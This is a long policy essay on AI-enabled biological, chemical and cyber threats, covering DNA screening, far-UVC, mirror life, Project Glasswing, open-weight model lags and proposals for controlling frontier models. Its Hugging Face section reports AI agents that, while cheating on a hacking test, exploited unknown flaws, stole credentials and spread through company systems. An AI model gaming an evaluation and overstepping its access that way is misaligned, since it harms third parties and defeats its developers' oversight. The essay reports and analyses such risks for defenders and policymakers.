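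Some of the strongest supporters of DNA screening now expect less of it. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), writing for Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that has made DNA security a priority, say they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. But they acknowledge that AI agents and new laboratory methods have weakened today's checks, and that screening may one day become less robust than they had hoped. As far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

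Screening DNA orders can't stop someone who doesn't need to place one. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that there are many ways to modify organisms without making their DNA from scratch. She considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

### Finding an outbreak early

When infections double every week, noticing the disease three weeks sooner leaves defenders with an eighth as many cases. Doctors usually test for diseases they already suspect, so they can mistake a new one for influenza for some time. *Metagenomic sequencing* avoids this by reading all the genetic material in a sample, including any from pathogens nobody was looking for. Britain's National Health Service already uses it for rapid detection at the bedside, according to the UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides*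 (2026). The government has also set up a "Biothreats Radar" to bring together reports of threats.

How well sequencing works depends on how many people it covers. Suppose hospitals sequence a sample from one in every thousand infected people. After *n* infections, the chance that they have sampled at least one is 1 − 0.999^*n*. In the example outbreak, this is about 50% after two weeks, when 700 people have been infected, and about 95% after four weeks, when 3,100 have. If hospitals sampled only one in ten thousand, reaching the same chance would take ten times as many infections, or a little over three more weeks.

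Someone has to recognise threats in sequencing data, and AI may be good at this. The American start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-designed pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Early warning can still fail if the disease spreads widely before anyone feels ill, if it starts in a country without such testing, or if officials wait for certainty before they act.

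### Masks, filters and ultraviolet light

Filters and good masks catch small particles of every kind, so an attacker can't get past them by changing a pathogen's genes. *Far-UVC light* is short-wavelength ultraviolet light that damages microbes but mostly doesn't get past the outer layers of the skin and eyes, so lamps can use it to clean the air in occupied rooms. However, the lamps produce some ozone, and researchers still know little about the effects of many years of exposure to the light.

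If an infected person breathes out virus at a steady rate, the amount in the air settles at a level inversely proportional to how fast the room gets clean air. Suppose ventilation replaces the air twice an hour. Adding filters or lamps that remove as much virus as six more replacements an hour brings the total to eight, so the amount of virus in the air falls to a quarter of its previous level.

Suppose half of all infections in the example outbreak happen in rooms that get this equipment, and that the risk falls in proportion to the amount of virus. The equipment prevents three-quarters of that half, or 37.5% of all infections, so each person infects 1.25 others instead of two. After 14 weeks there are about 2,300 new infections a week instead of 1.6 million. If masks also prevented 30% of the remaining infections, each person would infect fewer than 0.9 others and the outbreak would shrink.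 Neither measure requires identifying the pathogen, and slowing the outbreak would give developers much more time to make a vaccine.

Clean air and masks are the best answer to Amodei's argument about speed, but they work only if the equipment is already in place. Few buildings have far-UVC lamps, and a country can't refit all its schools in the first month of a pandemic. Clean air does less for people who live together or talk face to face, and it doesn't stop diseases that spread through food, water or insects. Masks fail if they fit badly or people won't wear them. An attacker can't make these weaknesses much worse, and more money can reduce most of them.

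Governments have put much less into protection that doesn't involve drugs than into new technology for detection and medicine. In 2026 Britain held a competition for biosecurity companies in which such protection was one of three themes. The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers* gives the total for all three as up to £2 million. That would barely equip a few large hospitals, though this one competition is not the whole British budget.

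### Finding out who did it

Attribution, or tracing an attack to the people behind it, can deter attackers who fear punishment, but it has been slow in the past. Investigators took almost seven years to name their suspect in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American officials, thinks methods have improved since then but are not fully ready for the next attack. It also warns that AI could help people design agents that existing methods can't trace.

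AI could also improve attribution. In *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), the Commission asks the United States to invest in AI for microbial forensics, the study of a germ for clues to its origin. Google DeepMind has tried a different approach, SynthID Bio, which puts a hidden mark into proteins that AI designs. The mark could help trace a design made with a cooperating company's tool. But a competent attacker would choose a tool that doesn't add the mark, or disable the marking in a model whose weights were public.

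Attribution probably deters states more than anyone else, because a state has a territory and a government to lose. It does little to deter people who want to die or don't expect to be caught. The Belfer Center proposes "deterrence by resilience", which means preparing so well that an attack would probably achieve little. That might discourage even some people who don't fear punishment.

### RAND's layers and Britain's new laboratory

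None of these defences would stop every attacker on its own. On 18 August 2026, RAND published a strategy that combines nine of them. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one extends screening of products and customers. Three are meant to deter attacks through early warning, identifying attackers and responding rapidly to outbreaks. The last two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and sharing warning signs between companies and governments. RAND planned for a disaster at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which killed about seven million people by the official count.

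Layers of defence help because an attacker has to get past all of them, but they are not fully independent. A government with its own laboratories can avoid several at once, because it doesn't need to buy DNA from a company that screens orders or ask a monitored chatbot for help. RAND therefore relies on deterrence against states.

Sharing warning signs could also close some gaps in screening. One company may notice odd questions to an AI model, while others each receive a small order that looks harmless. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains that such signals may form a pattern only when someone sees them together, and that no company or agency can build a system to combine them alone. Such a system would also collect a lot of information about innocent scientists, so it would need strict rules about who could use it.

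Open-weight models undermine measures that restrict or monitor the use of AI. Screening, early warning, attribution and outbreak response still work, because they deal with physical materials and sick people. The better open-weight models become at biology, the more RAND's strategy depends on those four measures. RAND expects some of the strategy's measures to take years to build, and several to lose much of their effect if the United States acts alone. Steph Guerra, who led the RAND work, told Axios that AI has luckily not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

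In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The lab will be an independent nonprofit and will first work on early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments. A further £65 million will pay for surveillance and medical countermeasures outside the lab, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

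Two-thirds of the laboratory's £300 million consists mainly of credits for AI. Its scientists can use them to analyse samples or compare drug candidates, but not to pay for masks, trial volunteers or factories. The laboratory will therefore help most with the steps that were already fast in 2020, unless design is the hard part for the next pathogen.

### Mirror life

Some biological dangers might defeat all these preparations, and the most discussed is *mirror life*. Many of life's molecules can take two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, but living things use only one of them. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life* (2025) explains that natural DNA is built from right-handed parts and natural proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would have both reversed. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so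 they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the natural predators of bacteria might not be able to digest it.

Nobody has made such an organism. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to any attempt to make one. The group, which included two Nobel laureates, published a 299-page technical report with its warning, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. The scientists feared that an escaped mirror bacterium could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants and spread without limit. They wrote in *Science* that without compelling evidence of safety, mirror organisms "should not be created", as Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports.

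Most scientists who have since discussed this publicly agree that nobody should make a whole mirror organism. They disagree about how likely it is and how much research to stop. Some doubt that anyone could do it soon, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. The technical report estimated one to a few decades, and in March 2026 a United Nations scientific advisory board concluded that the ability was growing, according to BBC Science Focus.

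The molecular biologist Ting Zhu thinks people have overstated the danger and warns against holding back basic research. According to Villpress, other sceptics point out that the human body can detect some mirror sugars, so it might not be completely defenceless. Individual mirror molecules can't reproduce, and some may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) therefore distinguishes them from mirror organisms, though it notes that some scientists would also forbid some of the steps between the two. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has gone further and recommended a worldwide moratorium.

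If the warning is right, mirror bacteria would be far harder to defend against than a pandemic virus. Filters catch particles by size and ultraviolet light damages mirror molecules as readily as natural ones, so both would still protect people indoors. But masks and filters can't protect wild animals or crops in open fields. Sequencing machines rely on natural enzymes that can't read mirror DNA, so hospitals would need new tests. Some drugs might work, but in slides presented at the National Academies, researchers who wrote the warning called medical countermeasures possible but insufficient.

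The only reliable defence against mirror life would be to prevent anyone from creating it. For now, the work is so difficult that the few laboratories able to attempt it could agree not to. Amodei worries that an AI much stronger than today's could work out how to do it and help someone carry it out. If such a model's weights were public, an agreement among those laboratories would no longer be enough. Mirror life may therefore be an attacker-dominant threat, but the technology to create it doesn't yet exist, and scientists have inferred its harms without being able to test them.

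### How much of the asymmetry preparation can remove

For ordinary pathogens, the attacker's advantage is real but not permanent. In a 2025 RAND study that *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarises, Casey Aveggio and colleagues identified five asymmetries between attack and defence in biology. Four favour the attacker, and preparation can reduce each of them:

- *Speed.* Germs multiply faster than people can make vaccines. Clean air and masks can slow the spread enough to change this.
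- *Cost.* Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines and stockpiles cost billions. But COVID-19 cost the world trillions, so rich countries can afford to spend billions on defence.
- *Choice.* An attacker can pick any of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or alter one. This matters for defences that target a single pathogen, such as vaccines, but much less for filters.
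- *Failure.* An attacker can fail many times, while defenders may not survive one failure. With several layers, though, one failure need not be fatal, and each failed attempt gives investigators another chance to find the attacker.

The fifth asymmetry favours defenders, who have more money, better equipment and no need to hide. Aveggio and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI spreads. Publishing the weights of a model that is very good at biology would shrink it further, unless controls kept attackers from getting the materials and equipment they needed to act on the model's advice.

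Amodei accepts that future technology could shift the balance towards defence. His claim that attackers have the advantage is strongest where defenders must identify a pathogen and then make a countermeasure specific to it, because trials and deliveries take months even with very good AI. Screening avoids that delay by controlling access to materials, but it becomes less effective as attackers find other ways to get them. Masks, filters and far-UVC lamps don't require defenders to identify the pathogen or control materials. No government has yet installed them on a large scale, so it isn't known whether well-funded defenders would still lose to an airborne disease.

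Timing remains a problem because a developer can publish weights in a day, while a country needs years to improve its buildings. The American screening rule doesn't take full effect until October 2027. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, the public will by then be able to download models as capable as the closed models of spring 2027.

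## Chemical attacks and cyberattacks compared with biological ones

A country can't refit its buildings between one model release and the next, so defenders against biological attacks need a long head start. Against other kinds of attack, defenders may need less time, or a model may give attackers less help. AI companies often treat chemical and biological weapons as one category of risk, although a poison, unlike a germ, can't spread from person to person. Supporters of open weights find their best evidence in computer security.

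### Chemical weapons

A toxic chemical doesn't reproduce, so an attacker needs about twice as much of it to poison twice as many people in the same way. A contagious germ reproduces in the people it infects and spreads to others, which is how 100 infections a week can become 1.6 million in 14 weeks.

In the best-known terrorist attack with a chemical weapon, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. They killed 14 people, including a woman who died of her injuries in 2020, and injured thousands. The cult had trained chemists and, by common estimates, spent about $30 million on its chemical programme. It had also built a factory to make sarin by the tonne, but never got it working properly. The official death toll of COVID-19 is about 500,000 times that of the subway attack.

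Aum had no AI, so its attack can't show how much AI would help an attacker. Production problems limited the damage, and better technical advice might have solved some of them, so the attack also doesn't show that chemical attacks must stay small. The Syrian government, which had military stocks of sarin, killed about 1,400 people at Ghouta in 2013, by the US government's estimate.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes an experiment by Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for drugs. Their model normally avoided molecules that it predicted would be toxic. They made it prefer such molecules, and in less than six hours it proposed 40,000 that met their threshold. Some were known nerve agents that were not in its training data. The model predicted that some of the new molecules would be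 more toxic than known nerve agents.

Nobody made any of these molecules, so the researchers couldn't say how many of the new ones are that poisonous, or whether a chemist could produce them. Testing the whole list at one molecule a day would take a laboratory 110 years. An attacker also has little need for new poisons when the known ones are deadly enough. New molecules might slip past controls that list chemicals by name, although the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, covers any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon. The experiment does show that scarce compute gives little protection here, since the researchers needed only a specialised model and their company's own server.

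Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns general language models. Mirza and colleagues tested leading models on more than 2,700 chemistry questions in 2025. On average, the best models beat the best human chemists in the study, though they failed some basic tasks and were overconfident. Police said the man who blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had used ChatGPT while planning, and the FBI said a man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that May had used an AI chat program. Only the attacker died in each case, and nobody has shown that he would have failed without AI. The Crimson Flare report on altered models likewise didn't show that a beginner could make a working weapon. There seems to be no chemical equivalent of the Active Site trial, so how much AI helps with practical work is unknown.

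Defenders can control chemicals more easily than germs. Someone with a tiny sample of a germ can grow more, but a large chemical attack takes large quantities, and sellers and police may notice a large order. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires governments to declare factories that handle the most dangerous chemicals and to let inspectors in. These controls have gaps, because many poisonous chemicals have ordinary industrial uses and a government can make weapons in its own factories.

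Wide access to AI might therefore lead to more chemical attacks, but the harm would grow only in proportion to the number of attacks. Ten more like the one in Tokyo would kill about 140 people, and governments could tighten controls after the first. Scott Alexander's wait-and-see approach makes much more sense for chemical weapons than for a contagious germ, whose first release could kill millions.

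### What makes software different

A computer attack can spread by itself. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry copied itself onto more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across Britain. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it. A security researcher registered a web address that the program checked before it ran, which stopped most of the spread within a day, faster than any medical remedy for a new disease has ever worked.

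A software company can copy a fix to a billion computers at almost no cost, whereas a factory has to make each dose of a vaccine. But a vaccine also protects people who don't take it. If each infected person would otherwise infect two others, an outbreak shrinks once more than half the population is immune. A software fix doesn't protect other computers from a hacker who chooses targets directly. If 99% of a million computers have the fix, the remaining 10,000 are as exposed to that hacker as before.

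A cyberattack requires no rare materials either. A model can carry out the attack itself, while a biological attack still requires someone to do the laboratory work, so a better model removes a larger share of the difficulty of a cyberattack. A better model helps defenders in the same way, because it can find and fix flaws in their own code.

### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

The lag between the best closed models and the open-weight models that later match them gives defenders time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute measured this lag in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as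 a closed model released almost seven months before it.

The range of four to seven months comes from AISI's tests. The simulated network had no defenders fighting back, so the tests can't show how a model would do against a well-protected company. AISI also tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, so the range is a poor guide to how far open models trail in biology.

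Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had delayed releasing. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a study by Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

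These lags are longer than the 64 days that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro's general ability. One likely reason is that in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI doesn't assume that open models will match those jumps on the same schedule.

An attacker may also be able to make up for the lag by spending more. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks that take a human 3.1 hours when given two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when given ten million. The length of task the best models could complete had been doubling every 5.7 months, so using five times as many tokens gave about the same gain as ten months of progress. If open-weight models benefit as much, an attacker could more than close the gap on a single target by paying for a longer attempt.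 This would be cheap, since AISI estimates that a full attempt at the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the older closed models. Defenders can also buy more tokens, but they need them for every program they use.

### Project Glasswing and the pile of unfixed flaws

Anthropic tried to use the lag to give defenders a head start. It judged Mythos Preview too good at hacking to release publicly, and gave it to defenders first through Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) announced the programme on 7 April with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. If open-weight models trail by six to seven months, the head start would end in October or November. Project Glasswing is a rough test of how much defenders can do in that time, though no one can observe what would have happened without it.

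Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that defenders at Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Several partners were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Fixing the flaws was slower than finding them, because people still had to confirm each one, write a repair and get it to users.

Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser shows how well defenders can use AI models to find and fix security bugs. According to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Some of the bugs the models found were 15 or 20 years old. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla had already built a system that tested each suspected bug automatically, so its engineers wasted little time on false alarms.

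Outside researchers had earlier reported several ways to break out of the protected area of Mozilla's browser, all by the same general route. Mozilla changed the design to close the whole route instead of repairing the flaws one at a time. When the AI models later searched for flaws, Mozilla found that they tried this route many times and failed. Such a change works even against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which partly answers Sotos's worry that every new attack might need its own remedy.

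Volunteers maintain much of the world's free software, and they have had a harder time. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for open-source software as of 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those companies | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
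| Repaired in a published update | 629 |

Almost seven months after the project began, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic adds that a published fix may not yet be on most users' computers.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is even more pessimistic. It counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September, while the list of possible flaws grew by almost 12,000. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the two counts differ because VulnCheck used the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, whereas the dashboard counts every reported flaw for which a repair has been released. He also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and that outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft have quietly repaired in their own products.

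Repairs look less stalled in the broader count. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 repairs in September. By November, repairs had risen by 49% and possible flaws by 45%, so the backlog had grown at about the same rate.

Many of the unrepaired flaws may not matter much. Garrity, who writes VulnCheck's reviews, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, rejected 19 of 34 published reports about it from Anthropic's scanner because they described no security flaw, and confirmed six as minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The other nine were still awaiting assessment when VulnCheck published its review.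 Mistaken reports also take up time that volunteers could spend on real flaws.

VulnCheck also criticizes Anthropic's ledger because more than a fifth of its entries are duplicates, but this may be good news for defenders. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws. They benefit only once the flaws are repaired, though, and until then the overlap means that an attacker with a similar AI model could find them too.

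The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that Anthropic's Mythos model gave defenders much of a head start. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and objects that Anthropic has published too little for others to check. AISI did find that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. But those simulations test skill at breaking into networks, which is not quite the same as finding new flaws in code.

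Companies that repair their own software have moved much faster than volunteers. Anthropic says business customers used a less capable public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could change their code without waiting for anyone else. A head start seems to help most where the same organisation finds the flaw, writes the repair and controls the update.

### More flaws on record, but a small share exploited

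AI has greatly increased the number of software flaws that people report. Researchers and companies record these flaws in a public catalogue called CVE. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries in 2026 up to 9 November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026). Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 serious flaws reported by 21 major organisations in July, five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

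Part of the rise has other causes. People are looking harder, there is more software to search, and some organisations have been adding old flaws to the records, as Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) explains. The forecasters it cites say attackers use far fewer flaws than are reported. They expect the work of maintaining code to roughly double, but the work of keeping existing systems up to date to stay fairly steady.

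Attackers have used only a small share of the flaws that people have found with AI's help. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found confirmed attacks using 14 of 1,061 such flaws in the first half of 2026. That is 1.3%, roughly the same as the 2025 share for all flaws, which was about 1%.

Even if attackers exploit the same share of known flaws, they exploit more flaws as the total grows. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate therefore rose by about two-thirds. VulnCheck's wider count includes almost 500 exploited flaws in the first half of the year. *ИИ выявляет в два раза больше уязвимостей в ПО* (2026) reports that, by this count, exploited flaws increased by only 10%, while known flaws increased by 45%. Both companies can count only attacks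 that someone noticed, and attackers may not yet have tried to exploit the newest flaws.

In both counts, discoveries have grown faster than attacks, as we would expect if most people searching with AI want to repair what they find. Garrity concludes that, for now, frontier models probably help defenders more than attackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. This is encouraging for premise 3. However, the counts don't measure damage, and one flaw in a common program can affect thousands of organisations.

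Defenders also have less time. The median delay between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). The article also reports that exploited flaws rose from 10.5 to 18 a month, while those the maker didn't know about rose only from 8 to 11. Google's researchers think most of the recent growth comes from attacks on flaws that already have a patch.

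Publishing a repair can help attackers because it shows them where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model could turn published repairs into working attacks before users had received the update. The capability lag gives little protection here, since attackers no longer have to do the hard work of finding the flaw. Faster and more automatic updates would help much more than a better model for finding flaws.

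### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Defenders sometimes need a model that will handle dangerous material. Hugging Face learned this in July 2026, when AI agents broke into its systems through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and spread through several groups of its computers over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion. Staff then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

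Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack log with leading closed models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on the company's own machines. It helped them finish in hours what would usually take days, and they didn't have to share the stolen credentials with an outside company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have such a model tested and ready before they need it.

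OpenAI later identified the intruders as its own models, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model were trying to cheat on a hacking test and used at least three previously unknown flaws to do it, according to Epoch AI. The attack happened even though OpenAI kept the models' weights private, and Hugging Face investigated it with the help of publicly available weights. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that the incident showed the need for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

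This is evidence for the defenders' case, but it is only one incident, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. The company says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Closed developers can also make exceptions for defenders. Anthropic, for example, lets approved security professionals work without some of its safeguards. Since August, it has also let customers get the results of code scans by its stronger model, Mythos 5, without using the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

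Such exceptions have limits. A company has to apply before an attack, and it may not want to send stolen passwords to an outside supplier during one. Scan results help it repair its code but not reconstruct an intrusion. An organisation with the hardware and staff to run an open-weight model can avoid these problems.

According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers Delangue's optimism overstated because a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a criminal gang can. A hospital with a free copy of GLM-5.2 would still need someone to run it and someone else to replace the old software the model found unsafe. If hospitals get equal access before they get that help, well-staffed companies may become safer while hospitals become easier targets.

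### The three fields side by side

Biological attacks are the most worrying of the three because a contagious pathogen can spread by itself, while a specific remedy takes months. The harm from a chemical attack depends more on the amount of poison used, and computer owners can usually install a patch as soon as one exists. A model that helped make software safer would still do more harm than good if it also helped someone start a pandemic.

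| | Biological | Chemical | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-spreading harm | Yes, if the germ is contagious | No | Sometimes, through programs that copy themselves |
| Speed of remedy | Months for a new vaccine; masks and clean air work at once if they are ready | Victims need treatment within minutes or hours | Often days or weeks for a repair, but much longer until everyone installs it |
| Scarcity of materials | Some, but a small sample can grow | Large attacks need large, often controlled supplies | Almost none |
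| Who gains from equal access | Probably attackers, until stronger defences are in place | Probably attackers, but supplies limit the harm | Defenders who can repair and update quickly; attackers where updates are slow |

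## Ways of dividing control between one owner and everyone

If equal access would help attackers, a government has a reason to limit who can use the strongest models, but any limit gives power to whoever enforces it. The proposals range from ownership by two governments to open release with much better defences. Each can be judged by whether anyone could still use AI to dominate everyone else or to cause mass harm.

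### A monopoly held by one or two states

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that attacker-dominant weapons make a monopoly necessary. It concerns *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence will let people make cheap weapons that could destroy civilisation.
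2. At least one of these weapons will be attacker-dominant. Mirror life is one candidate.
3. Fear of retaliation can restrain a few states, but not a large number of actors, some of them irrational or willing to die.
4. Training a model to any given level gets cheaper every year. A government that lets the technology spread first and polices it later will need more and more intrusive policing, and will still fail.
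5. So a central authority has to build superintelligence first and use its lead to stop everyone else from building it.

The writer expects the American and Chinese governments to nationalise their leading laboratories and then do this together, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both worked against the spread of nuclear weapons. Ordinary people could still use AI, but only after the authority had made sure it wouldn't help with weapons.

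The argument depends mostly on its second step, the writer's claim that defence spending must grow exponentially as threats and attackers multiply, while attackers can put all their effort into one gap, for example by starting two pandemics at once. The essay gives no calculation for this, and some defences don't need to grow that way, since an air filter that stops one germ also stops the other. Mirror life is a better example for the writer's claim because filters can't protect crops or wild animals from it. Still, the case for a monopoly applies only once a model could help someone make such a weapon, so it is not an argument against publishing weaker models.

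The essay also claims that life under the monopoly would probably be acceptable. Superintelligence would make goods so cheap that a few slightly generous rulers could give everyone a very good life. Less generous rulers couldn't stop them, because the generous ones would also have terrible weapons and could threaten to retaliate. The essay compares this to North Korea, whose nuclear weapons deter a much stronger United States.

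A reader who replied to the essay thinks this gets human nature wrong. Powerful people may slightly want to be generous, the reader argues, but many have a stronger desire to dominate others. The reader's example is North Korea, where weapons protect the government and citizens who cannot threaten it live under terrible oppression. In this reader's view, ordinary people gained political rights when guns let a peasant kill a knight, and they will keep those rights only if they can still harm the powerful. The reader therefore calls cheap weapons that favour attackers "a good thing".

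The first half of this reply is convincing. The essay's safeguard works only among people who have the weapons, and under a monopoly almost nobody has them. Two states might restrain each other abroad, but neither would protect the other's citizens from their own rulers.

The second half is much weaker. A peasant could aim a gun at a particular knight, but nobody can aim a pandemic at a dictator, who probably has better masks and doctors than the people making the threat. If a million people could each start a pandemic, one of them probably would eventually. People need some power over their rulers, but it should come from things like courts, elections and rival sources of expertise.

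A monopoly is therefore the worst possible arrangement for preventing domination. It is better at preventing mass harm because far fewer people could cause it, though the owners still could, deliberately or by accident. A weaker version would keep the monopoly only until defences were in place, but the owners would then have to give up their power voluntarily.

### Several closed developers that watch one another

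A less drastic option is for several companies to keep their weights private and sell access to almost everyone. Customers can switch if one company treats them badly, and each company has a reason to expose its rivals' failings. The companies can also monitor accounts and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Most of the strongest American models are already available in roughly this way.

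Rivals can test only the models that a company sells, though, and someone planning to seize power would use the company's unreleased ones. Outside inspectors could help. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a draft bill that Anthropic has given members of Congress. Under the bill, evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each large developer and its models, and would have to report certain imminent dangers to the department within 72 hours.

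The government could block a model only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. It could not block a model for being secretly loyal to the developer's chief executive. The blocking power, which is meant for mass harm, would therefore do little to prevent domination.

Companies that watch one another may also collude against everyone else. The leading laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that laboratories using the exemption be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once independent evaluators have tested them for risks.

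This trade would give the public published models in return for letting competitors cooperate. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to release, without threatening their makers' trade secrets. The Manhattan Institute believes such models are possible but admits that the range is narrow. The laboratories would still keep their best models to themselves, so the public would have a useful fallback but could not match the laboratories.

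### Defenders first, everyone later

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed keeping dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, replies in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that this can't work for long. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the best models at any given time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a beginner make smallpox.

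The frontier of AI gets more expensive to reach every year, so governments can keep track of the few organisations able to reach it. But any fixed level of capability gets cheaper over time, so more people can reach it. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first the government could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually it would have to watch everyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

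One policy rarely addresses both domination and mass harm, partly because domination depends mainly on who has the most advanced AI, while mass harm depends on AI reaching a fixed level of capability. Limits on very large computing clusters may work for years against a company or state that wants to pull ahead of all others, but they soon stop working against a terrorist who needs only an older model.

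Toner therefore recommends preparing defenses during the *adaptation buffer*, her term for the time between the first model with a dangerous capability and the spread of that capability. Defenders then know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They can screen DNA orders, stockpile masks, monitor diseases, teach power companies about new kinds of hacking, and plan how to recover from an attack. Many of these measures don't involve AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly calls for more work on adaptation alongside efforts to restrict what models can do.

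Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying the release of weights. Researchers can also lengthen it by predicting a capability before any model has it, and good forecasts can matter as much as delay. Suppose a defence takes eleven months to set up, about as long as the American rule on DNA orders needs to take full effect. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six months, the government must start setting it up five months before the first closed model becomes dangerous.

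Toner acknowledges that this may not be enough. If AI improves very fast, several threats may arrive at once, or the buffer may not leave enough time to adapt. She also limits her argument to misuse by people and is less hopeful that adaptation would help against AI that escapes human control.

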